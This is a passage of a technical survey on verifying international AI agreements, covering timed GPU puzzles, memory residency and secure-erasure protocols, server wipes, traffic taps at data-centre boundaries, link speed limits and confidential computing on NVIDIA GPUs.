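The verifier can check the 9 without repeating the chain. Three squarings raise 4 to the power 8, and a hash of the puzzle and its answer determines a prime, say 3. Since 8 = 2 × 3 + 2, the prover supplies 4² = 16, and the verifier confirms that 16³ × 4² also leaves a remainder of 9. This saves no work with such small numbers, but the check is still short for a real chain of about a million squarings.

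One chain uses only a small part of a GPU, so the verifier sends many at once. Adding chains increases the total work done per second until the CUDA cores are full, after which more chains only make the batch take longer. On the T4, a batch of 256 chains took 5.22 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.018 seconds. Doubling the length of the chains roughly doubled the time. Because the time doesn't depend on luck, a verifier can learn much more from one round than from one round of a hash puzzle.

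### Matrix puzzles

Neither of these puzzles uses the tensor cores, which perform most AI computation. More than 90 percent of the arithmetic in large language models is matrix multiplication (a matrix is a table of numbers). The third probe is therefore a proof of work in which each attempt is a matrix multiplication. The GPU generates two matrices, *A* and *B*, from the verifier's challenge, multiplies them and hashes the product *C*. If the hash misses the target, the GPU tries the next pair.

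The verifier can check *C* without repeating the multiplication by using Freivalds' algorithm. The verifier picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. For example, suppose *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If *r* is (1, 1), both *A*(*Br*) and *Cr* equal (41, 93). If the prover had returned 23 instead of 22, *Cr* would be (42, 93) and the verifier would notice the error, but it would miss the error if *r* were (1, 0).

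A wrong product passes each round at most half the time, so it passes all five rounds in these tests at most once in 32 times. For matrices with 32,768 rows, five rounds need about 2,200 times fewer multiplications than computing the product, so checking takes far less work than in SAGE. But the verifier needs all of *C*, which at this size has more than a billion entries and takes up about 4 gigabytes at 32 bits per entry. The verifier also has to tolerate small differences, because GPUs round fractional numbers.

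The published timings for this probe do not match its description. At the stated difficulty, a solution should require 1,024 multiplications on average, which would take an H100 more than a minute even at peak speed. The paper reports averages of 1.3 seconds in one experiment and 2.3 seconds in another with the same stated settings. Comparisons within one experiment may still be valid, but a verifier could not use these figures to set a deadline.

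### From round times to a decision

Let λ be the number of puzzles per second that the verifier requires. It subtracts a fixed allowance for network delay from each round, averages the results to get *T*, and accepts if

*T* ≤ 1/λ

Suppose a verifier checks that a T4 GPU is free by requiring it to solve one hash puzzle every 20 seconds, so λ is 0.05 per second. In the experiments, a free T4 averaged 19.0 seconds per puzzle and would pass. Running TinyLlama, a small language model, at the same time raised the average to 33.3 seconds, so the T4 would fail. If the agreement let the operator use half the chip, the verifier could halve λ and allow 40 seconds per puzzle. A T4 running TinyLlama would then pass, but one running the larger Qwen2.5-7B would fail, at 51.6 seconds.

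This works only for long-run averages. Over 20 puzzles, a free T4 would average more than 20 seconds nearly four times in ten through bad luck alone. An appendix to the paper gives a more forgiving threshold for the total time of *n* puzzles, based on the chi-squared distribution. For 20 puzzles at λ = 0.05, and a 5 percent false-alarm rate for a GPU that only just meets the requirement, the limit is

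55.8/(2 × 0.05) = 558 seconds

or 27.9 seconds per puzzle. If the reported averages are right, a free T4 would fail about 3 percent of the time, while one running TinyLlama would pass about a quarter of the time. With Qwen2.5-7B, it would pass less than 1 percent of the time. Each decision would take more than six minutes.

Monfared and colleagues did not apply the threshold to their own measurements and reported no false alarm or missed detection rates. As with a timed checksum, a prover with faster code or a secretly faster GPU can answer on time and use the rest of the chip for something else.

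### What slows the answer

The researchers ran each probe alone and then beside language models of different sizes.

| Probe | GPU | Part it mainly loads | No other work | TinyLlama (2 GB) | Qwen2.5-7B (9 GB) | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash puzzle | T4 | CUDA cores and memory | 19.0 s | 33.3 s | 51.6 s | as previous column |
| Sequential chains | T4 | CUDA cores | 5.13 s | 6.87 s | 9.25 s | 6.04 s (Llama-2, 12 GB) |
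| Matrix puzzle | H100 | Tensor cores | 2.26 s | 3.00 s | 3.80 s | 4.69 s (Qwen2.5-72B, 48 GB) |

Every model delayed every puzzle, so the puzzles do respond to other work. But the delay is a poor guide to the other model's size. On the T4, Llama-2 took up the most memory and delayed the chains least. Monfared and colleagues explain that some models rely mainly on tensor cores and others on CUDA cores, and only those that rely on CUDA cores compete directly with the chains. On the H100, Qwen2.5-72B has about ten times as many weights as Qwen2.5-7B but added only 1.6 times as much delay.

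Research on sharing GPUs between customers helps to explain this. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (Elvinger, Strati and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways programs on the same GPU can slow each other down. A program may have to wait for registers before it can start. Programs on the same multiprocessor also compete for turns to issue instructions. Even programs on separate multiprocessors share a cache and the connection to GPU memory. On an H100, a program that only copied data slowed a language model by up to 30 percent, although the two ran on separate multiprocessors.

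How much a program slows down when it shares a GPU depends on what that program is doing. In *PairSight*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of AI operations side by side on separate parts of an A100. Operations that mostly did arithmetic hardly slowed, while some that relied on memory took more than twice as long. Across 7,700 pairs, the size of the slowdown was correlated with every measured property of the slowed operation and with none of its neighbour's. Among otherwise matched cases, however, heavier memory traffic from the neighbour usually meant a longer delay. A verifier knows its own puzzle, but to work out how much the program beside it was doing, it would also have to know what kind of program that was.

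A late answer to a timed puzzle is evidence that another program is competing for the GPU's resources, but that program may not be computing anything useful. Elvinger and colleagues ran a language model beside a program that only slept. The sleeping program held a few registers that the model needed, and the model's time per word fragment rose from 7.5 to 16.6 milliseconds. They did not test puzzles, but a puzzle that needs most of a multiprocessor's registers might have to wait in the same way.

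### The residency test

The fourth probe tests whether GPU memory is free. The verifier first has the GPU store a large buffer of random data, which can't be compressed. Later, it sends a challenge without warning. The GPU hashes the challenge together with pieces of the buffer, and each result determines which piece it reads next. An operator who needs the space for a model could move the buffer to the server's ordinary memory, but the GPU would then have to fetch the data over a much slower link.

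The researchers estimate the extra delay as

delay ≈ *S*/*B*

where *S* is the amount of data and *B* is the bandwidth of the link. With a hypothetical link of 50 gigabytes per second, fetching 60 gigabytes takes 1.2 seconds. GPU memory that delivers 3,000 gigabytes per second needs only 0.02 seconds, which is why the estimate leaves it out.

In the experiment, the buffer took up 60 of the H100's 96 gigabytes. Answers arrived more than 350 milliseconds later when the buffer was in the server's memory than when it was in GPU memory. At 50 gigabytes per second, 350 milliseconds is enough time to move only 17.5 gigabytes, so each test probably read just part of the buffer. The gap was much larger than the network delay of about 25 milliseconds in the remote tests. Reading the buffer shortly before a challenge made answers faster, but the two locations remained easy to distinguish.

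The buffer left 36 gigabytes free, enough to run TinyLlama or Qwen2.5-7B alongside it. The 48-gigabyte Qwen2.5-72B did not fit, so part of the buffer moved to the server's memory and the answers were visibly late. The operator could pass by keeping the whole buffer in GPU memory, but the model would then produce output much more slowly. The test can therefore limit the size of a model running at full speed, but it does not detect one small enough to fit beside the buffer. Protocols that fill or erase all of a device's memory are designed to leave no room for such a model.

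The verifier waits a random time of up to 120 seconds between tests, with every wait equally likely. The check-to-use gap therefore averages about a minute and is never much more than two minutes.

The researchers also propose a hardware fingerprint to discourage the operator from using a different kind of processor. GPU models differ slightly in how they round numbers and order additions, so a fixed calculation produces small errors characteristic of the model. The GPU would turn these errors into a key and use it to scramble the buffer. Two H100s should produce the same key, so the fingerprint can't show which of them answered. Monfared and colleagues accept this limitation, but an operator under an AI agreement may own thousands of identical GPUs. Alpay and Alpay's proposed timing fingerprint could expose an answer relayed from another chip, if it works when both chips are the same model.

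### What the probes cost

In ten-minute trials alongside five language models, the three kinds of puzzle ran continuously and increased the GPU's power use. The hash puzzles and sequential chains also noticeably reduced the models' output. The residency test ran only occasionally, so it had a negligible effect on power use and output, but it made 60 gigabytes of memory unavailable.

These drawbacks limit where the probes would be useful. A puzzle that fills the chip can give some assurance that a GPU declared idle is not doing much else, but it keeps the GPU busy with useless computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists a simpler option for idle chips, unplugging them and having cameras or inspectors confirm it. The residency test suits a chip that is allowed to run small models, because the buffer can take up whatever memory those models don't need.

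### Training or inference?

These experiments don't show that a puzzle can distinguish training from inference, because every language model in the tests was running inference. Both activities use the tensor cores and GPU memory, and the puzzles return only a time.

Training and inference often differ in how fully they use a chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives illustrative averages of 40 percent of a chip's peak for training and 20 percent for inference. But an operator could train less efficiently so that the two look alike. According to the same report, this might raise the cost of training by about 20 percent, which a state determined to break an agreement could afford.

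The residency test might do better, since training a model takes more memory than running it. A large enough buffer could leave room in a chip's memory to run an approved model but not to train it. The test could not rule out training a smaller model, and Monfared and colleagues did not try it for this purpose.

Richer measurements can distinguish training from inference, at least in the laboratory. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used the electric current a GPU drew to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may grow harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge, which may make even these measurements less useful to an agreement.

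## Filling or erasing memory to leave no room for other work

A machine can run a model only if the model is somewhere in its memory. If the verifier can make the operator fill all of that memory with data the verifier has chosen, there is no room for a second model. The residency test that Monfared and colleagues tried filled only part of a GPU's memory, which left space for small models. Protocols for erasing the memory of small devices aim to fill all of it.

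A proof of secure erasure shows that a device's memory was full of the verifier's data at one moment, so nothing from before that moment survives. A newer idea, memory exhaustion, would keep a GPU's memory full for as long as the chip is supposed to be idle.

### Proofs of secure erasure

Daniele Perito helped attack SWATT in 2009. A year later, Perito and Tsudik's *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* proposed that a verifier overwrite all of a device's memory instead of looking for malicious code in it. The exchange has four steps.

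1. The verifier sends as many random bits as the device has writable memory, and the device stores them.
2. The device sends them all back.
3. The verifier sends the program that the device should run.
4. The device confirms that the program has arrived.

The second step proves the erasure. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that keeps *b* bits of old data has no room for *b* of the new bits and has to guess them. The probability of guessing them all correctly is 2^(−*b*), or about one in 18 billion billion for 8 bytes of old data.

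This argument holds however fast the device is and however clever its software, so the verifier needs no deadline and no estimate of the fastest possible cheat. But the verifier must know how much memory the device has, and the device must have no outside helper, because a helper could store the random data for it. The device also needs a small read-only memory for the routines that receive and send the data. Perito and Tsudik assume that the attacker can change only software, and say that no software check can work in general against modified hardware. An operator who owns the machine could add memory that the verifier doesn't know about.

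Communication takes most of the time. Perito and Tsudik tested a wireless sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, whose radio carried about 11 kilobytes per second. Sending enough data to fill the memory took 59 seconds, and sending it all back would take about as long again.

The device can shorten its reply by returning a checksum of the data instead of the data itself. An ordinary hash would not be safe, because the device could compute it as the data arrived without storing anything. Perito and Tsudik therefore use a keyed checksum, which can't be started without the key, and use the last 128 or more bits of the random data as the key. The device must store the rest of the data until the key arrives. Computing the checksum took between 28 and 95 seconds, depending on the function, and two of the three functions they tried took longer than sending the data back would have.

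The device could save time by computing the checksum over a random tenth of its memory. In the paper's example, 1 percent of 5,120 blocks are missing and the verifier checks 512. The paper reports a 0.06 percent chance that the check includes none of the missing blocks, but its formula gives about 0.6 percent.

They also found a way to combine erasing a device with loading its new program. The verifier encrypts the program, which makes it look random, and sends it in the first step. Once the device proves that it has stored everything, the verifier reveals the key and the device decrypts the program in place.

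### Less data and less isolation

Sending enough data to fill a device's memory becomes impractical as memories grow. Instead, the verifier can send only a short seed, from which the device computes the data itself. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) traces this approach to a 2011 protocol by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs.

The filling must be slow to recompute, or the device could discard it and regenerate each piece on request. These protocols therefore make each piece, called a label, depend on earlier ones. For example,

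label 5 = *H*(5, label 2, label 4)

where *H* is a hash function that the seed determines. A device that has discarded label 5 can recompute it quickly if it still has labels 2 and 4. If those are missing too, it has to go further back. Designers arrange the dependencies so that long chains remain even after a device has discarded many labels, a property called depth robustness.

The 2011 protocol can fill the whole memory, but doubling the memory quadruples the work. In 2014 Karvelas and Kiayias published a version that needs much less work for large memories but guarantees erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

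Until 2019, all these protocols assumed that the device was isolated, which might require jamming its radio or putting it in a metal enclosure. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) proposed timing the device's answers instead, so that a distant helper could not reply in time. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues found that a device could pass this version after discarding data that later challenges could no longer test. They designed three new protocols and proved limits on how often a cheating device can pass.

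In all three, the device first fills its memory with no time limit. The verifier then requests randomly chosen blocks one at a time, with a short deadline for each answer. An outside helper may compute without limit before and between these requests, but it is too far away to receive a request and return the answer before the deadline. Li and colleagues had found that a timed checksum needs a long computation to expose cheating and a short one to exclude a helper. Here the long computation has no deadline, and only a lookup is timed.

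As with the random reads in a timed checksum, more rounds expose smaller gaps. A device that lacks a share *f* of the blocks and can't reconstruct them in time passes *r* rounds with a probability of about

(1 − *f*)ʳ

With a tenth of the memory missing, a device passes 71 rounds about 0.06 percent of the time. If only 1 percent is missing, the verifier needs nearly 700 rounds to reduce the device's chance of passing to 0.1 percent.

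Gil-Pons and colleagues implemented seven protocols on three small devices connected to a laptop by Bluetooth. The table gives results for the fastest device.

| Protocol | What the verifier sends | Full isolation needed | Share of memory erased | Time for 8 kilobytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | As much data as the memory holds | Yes | All, but without a formal proof | 23.2 s |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | A short seed | Yes | All | 1.9 s |
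| Karvelas and Kiayias | A short seed | Yes | 1/32 | 1.3 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, random data | As much data as the memory holds | No, if helpers are distant | 90% with 71 rounds | 29.7 s |
| Bursuc and colleagues, faster seed version | A short seed | No, if helpers are distant | 90% with 71 rounds | 7.2 s |

On this device, sending the data took far longer than computing it. On the two slower devices, which had simpler Bluetooth modules and computed hashes slowly, Perito and Tsudik's protocol was among the fastest, taking 2.4 and 2.9 seconds for 2 kilobytes. The tests compared the protocols' speed, but each overwrote only a fixed block of memory rather than erasing the whole device.

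### Keeping the memory full

After a proof of erasure, the device can load something else. A memory-exhaustion protocol would prevent this by making a GPU keep the verifier's data and repeatedly prove that the data is still there. The idea is at an early stage. When the sketch described here was written, its author thought it fairly likely to contain major errors and had not tried it on a GPU.

In the simplest version, the verifier fills 99 percent of the memory with random data and asks for it back at the end of the period. The sketch uses rounded figures for an H100, including 100 gigabytes of GPU memory and a 0.1 gigabyte-per-second connection to the verifier. At that speed, filling the memory would take about 17 minutes, and reading it back would take about another 17.

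A second version needs only a 100-bit seed. The GPU expands the seed with a deliberately slow function until the resulting string fills 99 percent of its memory. The verifier then sends a fresh 100-bit challenge, which the GPU expands to the same length with a faster function. The GPU multiplies the two strings digit by digit, adds up the results and reports whether the total is odd or even.

Suppose the stored data is 1011 and the expanded challenge is 1101. Multiplying them digit by digit gives 1, 0, 0 and 1, which add up to 2, so the answer is "even". Changing the first stored digit to 0 would make the total 1 and the answer "odd". A prover can guess one answer correctly half the time, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing ten in a row.

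The verifier reports a violation if an answer is wrong or takes more than twice as long as an honest one. Regenerating even a small missing part of the data should take far longer than that. A new challenge comes soon after each answer, so the GPU has almost no time for anything else.

An operator might instead keep some of the data on disk and fetch it when a challenge arrives. The GPU's arithmetic units can read about 3,200 gigabytes per second from GPU memory, while a disk supplies only about 10. Reading all 100 gigabytes from memory once takes about 0.03 seconds, and reloading them from disk takes about 10 seconds, more than 300 times as long. The gap is smaller when less data is missing. Reloading one gigabyte takes about 0.1 seconds, only about three times as long as the full read from memory. The GPU also has to expand each challenge, and any time this adds gives the operator longer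 to reload the missing data.

The server's main processor could also do some of the calculation. The author doubted that an H100 is fast enough by comparison to make this help useless, but had not checked. Matrix multiplication might make a better test because GPUs have a larger advantage at it.

In theory, a program can use memory that is already full by borrowing it and restoring the original data when it finishes. Complexity theorists call this catalytic computation. The protocol could not rule this out, though the author doubted that borrowed memory would be of much use.

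The author also doubted that the problem was well motivated. Inspectors can tell from a large data centre's power and cooling use whether it is switched off. If both governments want to keep running an approved model, they could put the GPUs somewhere like Greenland and have American and Chinese technicians set up each one together. Sharing a site would mean giving up sole control of their chips, so a remote test could still be attractive if it allowed useful work. The sketch includes a version for approved programs, but it would be enormously slow. It relies on program obfuscation, which hides how a program works while still letting it run. The author thought a similar but better motivated problem might exist.

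### Wiping a data-centre server

Periodic erasure could also delete whatever an operator may have accumulated on chips that are otherwise in normal use. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun testing this on data-centre hardware, and *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes the results.

The wipe is intended for NVIDIA's GB200, which combines processors and GPUs in one system. According to GIGABYTE, which sells racks of these systems, a full rack has 72 GPUs with up to 13.5 terabytes of fast memory and 36 processors with up to 17 terabytes of ordinary memory. Each of the rack's 18 compute trays therefore has up to about 1.7 terabytes of memory. The trays also have disks, and samdorey uses a figure of 15 terabytes of disk space for a GB200 system. The chips' registers and caches and the network switches contain smaller amounts of memory. Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe the switches.

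All of this has to be full at the same time. If the operator wiped one disk at a time, it could move hidden data to a disk that was not being wiped. Trays also have to be filled together, because the verifier may be unable to observe the traffic between them. Within a GB200, the processors and GPUs can also address each other's memory directly, as NVIDIA's *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM)* explains.

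A deadline on the answers would not necessarily expose data held in a neighbouring tray. Amodo's calculations allow 1 millisecond for each answer. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* estimates that a server can fetch data from another server's memory in 1 to 2 microseconds, hundreds of times faster. Its author knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can tell a server's own memory from another server's. Filling every tray at once removes the spare memory in neighbouring trays, but the verifier still has to disconnect any machine that is not part of the wipe.

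Some memory can't be wiped, because it holds the operating system, drivers and erasing program that carry out the wipe. Amodo starts each machine with a minimal version of Linux and builds the erasing program into the Linux kernel, since ordinary programs can't control physical memory directly. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer with 2 gigabytes of memory, the program overwrote more than 1,900 megabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. For larger systems, samdorey expects to leave less than 1 gibibyte (about 1.07 gigabytes) unwiped, but the GPU drivers still need work. *A system overview* lists as another open question what an operator could hide in parts of a flash disk that nobody can erase.

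The filling method comes from Bursuc and colleagues. Sending the data instead of having the device compute it would take 2 to 3 hours for the 500 terabytes that samdorey attributes to a rack, even at 400 gigabits per second. But computing the filling is also slow, because the device must calculate many intermediate labels that it doesn't keep. To fill 130 gibibytes with a single set of linked labels, it would have to compute about 2,000 times as many labels as it stored, which would take about 61 hours at the measured rate of 40.9 million hashes per second.

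Dividing the memory into small pieces, each with its own set of labels, greatly reduces this work. If the pieces are too small, though, a missing label is quick to recompute. The server's processor can compute 40,900 hashes in 1 millisecond, so recomputing a label must take more hashes than that. The method works in powers of two, so the smallest suitable number is 65,536. At the measured rate, that many hashes take 1.6 milliseconds, so an operator whose processor computed them 60 percent faster than the verifier assumed could recompute a label within the deadline.

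| Task | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Filling a GB200 tray's memory, without disks | 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests on a server with H200 GPUs |
| Filling a 1-terabyte disk | 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| Filling 15 terabytes of disk in a GB200 system | More than 24 hours | Scaled up from the single disk |

The disk was slow because its advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second applies only to short bursts. After about 12 gibibytes, the speed fell below 200 megabytes per second and stayed there. Writing to several disks in parallel might help, but Amodo had not yet tested this.

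The estimates for the GB200 are provisional. An earlier version of the post left out part of the security requirement, and samdorey has since corrected its figures. Amodo had not yet published timings for the questions asked after the memory is filled.

### What has to survive for training to continue

A successful wipe shows that no earlier data remains in the memory it covered. It doesn't show what the machine runs next, because the operator could load a forbidden model as soon as the wipe ends.

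A wipe would erase a training run's progress, which consists of its weights and pending adjustments, unless a copy survived elsewhere. Developers save this progress from time to time as a checkpoint. The operator of a declared run could save the latest checkpoint outside the cluster before a wipe and reload it afterwards. A hidden run's checkpoint would have to survive outside the cluster or in memory the wipe missed, and then be reloaded unnoticed. Wipes therefore depend on control over the cluster's connections. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes to provide this control by recording the traffic on every wire to the outside.

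*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes repeatedly wiping the memory of a cluster that may run only approved models. After each wipe, the operator would reload a model from the approved list over a fast connection. All other traffic would have to use a much slower connection, so reloading a checkpoint from a hidden run would take a long time. The verifier would have to check what came through the fast connection, or the operator could use it to restore the hidden run.

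The essay's author would want a wipe every few minutes to be confident that this method alone would substantially slow training, so that each wipe deleted a new checkpoint before it had fully arrived. Amodo estimates that a wipe would take 43 minutes even without disks, which is much too long for that. One such wipe a day would take up about 3 percent of the chips' time, plus the time to reload the model, but would leave a hidden run more than 23 hours between wipes. A wipe that included the disks would take the whole day. Amodo is considering whether data centres could keep their storage separate from the compute trays.

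The wipe must also be nearly complete. The essay considers a rack of 100 GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A hidden 1-gigabyte model would occupy only 0.005 percent of that memory, so the essay concludes that a wipe has to cover more than 99.99 percent. Amodo's target of less than 1 gibibyte unwiped would meet that standard if it applied to a whole GB200 rack, but if it applied to each of the rack's 18 trays, they could together retain up to 18 gibibytes. Finding such small gaps also takes many questions. By the formula given earlier, a device missing 0.01 percent of the data would still have a 0.1 percent chance of passing after about 69,000 rounds.

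The essay rates memory wipes as "maybe impractical" within a year, partly because firmware, the software built into components, may use memory that the verifier can't see. In a later note, the author was more optimistic about developing verification measures at short notice, but singled out two others as probably workable: re-running samples of a model's output and checking that declared work accounts for the memory in use.

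## Keeping outside help away from a monitored cluster

A timed test is valid evidence about a machine only if that machine computed the answer itself. This is hard to guarantee in an AI data centre, where thousands of identical GPUs are linked so that they can work almost as one computer. Any GPU not being tested could act as an outside helper.

### Link delays and timing margins

Timing a test can reveal a helper only if reaching the helper takes longer than the test's margin. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* estimates that reading another server's memory takes 1 to 2 microseconds (µs), compared with 0.07 to 0.2 µs for the server's own memory. The table compares the 1 to 2 µs estimate with the margins of earlier tests, as if each had run in a data centre with these read times.

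| Test | Margin | Exchanges with another server that fit into it, at 2 µs each |
|---|---|---|
| Pioneer (allowance beyond the honest time) | 250 µs | 125 |
| TrustCheckpoints (delay from the smallest cheat) | about 1,000 µs | 500 |
| SAGE (deadline beyond the average time) | 2,300 µs | 1,150 |
| Residency test (server memory instead of GPU memory) | 350,000 µs | 175,000 |

A helper as fast as the tested GPU might delay the answer by only a few microseconds, which is far too little to detect. Shorter tests don't solve the problem. By Li and colleagues' condition, a test can exclude a helper of any speed only if its computation takes less time than the round trip to the helper. A single pass through SAGE's loop already takes about 5 µs, and a test as short as VIPER's can check very little.

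*A system overview* calls a group of memory locations a "response-time domain" if their delays are too similar for the verifier to tell apart. On a carefully tuned connection, a probe beside a server might distinguish that server from its neighbours, because delays there vary by only tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds. From farther away, where delays vary more, many servers may form one domain. Most published memory tests need a probe close to the memory, so a large data centre would need many probes.

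The main proposals for AI agreements therefore control the cables and use timing, if at all, as an extra check.

### Recording what crosses the boundary

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every link between a data centre and the outside world. The verifier would receive only hashes of the traffic. The hashes would commit the operator to a record, because any later change to the data would produce a different hash. All traffic would pass through a gateway that removes unintended signals. A customer's question to a chatbot would travel as follows.

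1. The question arrives encrypted. The operator's equipment decrypts it and passes it to the gateway in packets, each with a header (delivery details) and a payload (the content).
2. Senders can choose some header values freely, and a free choice could carry a hidden message. The gateway overwrites these values with random numbers and keeps a table so that replies still reach the right place.
3. The gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them carry no message either.
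4. A processor hashes the payloads in groups and sends the hashes to the verifier along an optical fibre. A passive splitter, made by fusing glass fibres together, gives the operator a copy of the same light. The operator recalculates the hashes to confirm that nothing else went out.
5. The question reaches the GPUs, and the answer leaves through the same gateway.
6. The operator stores the text. The verifier can later pick any hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the calculation.

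Neither side alone may choose the random numbers in step 2, since it could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two with XOR. If the operator's number is 1011 and the verifier's is 0110, the gateway uses 1101. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one of the two numbers is unpredictable.

The hashes could reveal secrets if each covered too little text. Language models produce text in fragments called tokens, from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month, so they recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing packets in larger groups.

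The storage needed would be large but affordable. In their worst case, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs produces 200 million tokens per second and sends each one separately. The operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) on about €22.5 million of hard disks. They estimate this at less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre.

Taps at the boundary don't show what the GPUs inside are doing. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the results of hidden work from leaving, and say that preventing the work itself needs other checks. The same limit applies when a workload gets help from other hardware. The taps would record an answer from beyond the boundary, which the operator might have to explain, but not one from another GPU inside, because it would never reach the gateway.

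Some hidden information could also still leak out, mostly through the small rounding differences that a checker has to tolerate when it repeats a calculation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. Across 200,000 fully used GPUs, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a 1-terabyte model in less than three days. They therefore prioritize making the calculations exactly repeatable.

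### Limiting the speed of links

Another approach is to let the cluster communicate, but too slowly for large-scale training. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each adjustment takes one byte, so the GPUs exchange 1 terabyte after every training step. At 500 gigabytes per second, the exchange takes 2 seconds. At 1 gigabyte per second it takes about 17 minutes, and at 10 megabytes per second about 28 hours. A chatbot's questions and answers are small enough to fit through a much slower link than training needs.

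*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to keep chips' communication outside an approved group below 1 gigabyte per second. The proposal began with a request for comment from the US Bureau of Industry and Security. The paper rates built-in limits as speculative because no chip has one, but it considers limits on the equipment around the chips achievable in the near term. It finds no published analysis of what speed limit would prevent frontier training without harming other scientific computing.

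Training methods that need less communication weaken these limits. Each group of machines can train its own copy of the model and exchange compressed updates only occasionally. The paper reports models of up to 10 billion weights trained across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and developers have since trained the 72-billion-weight Covenant-72B in a similar way. These runs were all far smaller than a frontier run, so the slowdown at that scale is uncertain.

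A speed limit on the network link also does little to isolate a machine during a timed checksum, because the answer is only a few bytes long and a slow link can deliver it almost as quickly as a fast one. The limit would obstruct a helper that had to send many gigabytes, as in a residency test.

### Checking without a shared chip

*A system overview* combines taps, physical security and later inspection into one design for rival states. For inference, the monitored unit could be as small as a few hundred GPUs. Training would require a boundary around the whole run, or taps on the much faster links between GPUs.

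The inspection would take place in an isolated room inside the operator's data centre. At least three computers, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party, would receive the same data and examine it separately. A result would leave the room only if their results matched. Each computer could pass the heavy calculation to a fast GPU that nobody trusts. That GPU would receive the declared inputs but not the declared output, so it could not just return the expected answer.

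Both proposals avoid any processor that both sides would have to trust, because neither could be sure that such a chip had not been sabotaged. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding a component or altering the layout. The change would be very hard to find, even with an electron microscope. *A system overview* adds that arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that nuclear rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. A fibre splitter contains no electronics, so inspectors from both sides can examine the glass under a microscope.

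The design relies less on trusting the chip and more on securing the building. Guards or cameras would have to monitor who entered and which devices they touched, and sensors would have to detect radio and sound signals. Inspectors would also need to check the cabling and sample the equipment. Power lines and radio could carry data past the taps, so the design includes filters, enclosures and jamming. It aims to limit such leaks to kilobits per second, since stopping them completely is much harder. At 1 kilobit per second, a 1-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak. These measures require far more access than rival governments can currently count on.

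Most of the individual parts exist, but nobody has built the whole system.

| Part | State of development |
|---|---|
| Taps that copy and record traffic | In commercial use; the German stock exchange's operator used 60 such devices in Frankfurt |
| Device that cleans headers and timing | Rice University researchers built one from a reprogrammed network switch; a version in fixed circuits does not exist |
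| Complete gateway | A design, with a software simulation that ran at 39 megabits per second; a typical link carries 100,000 |
| Room of computers that check one another | A design; arms-control researchers have built simpler devices that analyse warhead measurements and release only a verdict |
| Network probe that tells one server's memory from another's | No known demonstration |

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They also want specialists to attack the design, because the case for its security is so far only theoretical.

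### What signed reports from a GPU can add

A signature can show which of many identical GPUs answered, which is hard to tell from timing. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, each of its Blackwell GPUs contains a private key, fixed during manufacture, that anchors signed reports on the state of the hardware. A neighbouring GPU does not have that key, so a fast link does not help it pass as the GPU being checked.

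*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) argues that commercial demand makes this approach promising. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use protected virtual machines to show customers that nobody can read their data. An inspector could make much the same check as a customer's app, and the approved software could include rules on logging and access. Companies would have a reason to maintain the system even without an agreement, an advantage the gateway lacks.

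Confidential computing now causes only a modest slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a server with eight B200 GPUs. Protection reduced inference throughput by about 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software and by 30 to 40 percent with poorly configured software. Training slowed by 10 to 13 percent in most configurations because the GPUs had to encrypt the data they exchanged. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, but NVIDIA reports a similar inference slowdown of 1 to 7.5 percent on the newer B300.

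Eight GPUs are still far fewer than a large training run needs. When servers exchange data, a network card normally reads and writes GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that protected mode blocks this, so the data has to pass through the main processors over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes per second. They did not measure how much this would slow work spread over several servers. NVIDIA announced a larger protected unit, the Vera Rubin NVL72, at the CES trade show in 2026. VentureBeat reports that it encrypts the connections among all 72 GPUs in a rack.

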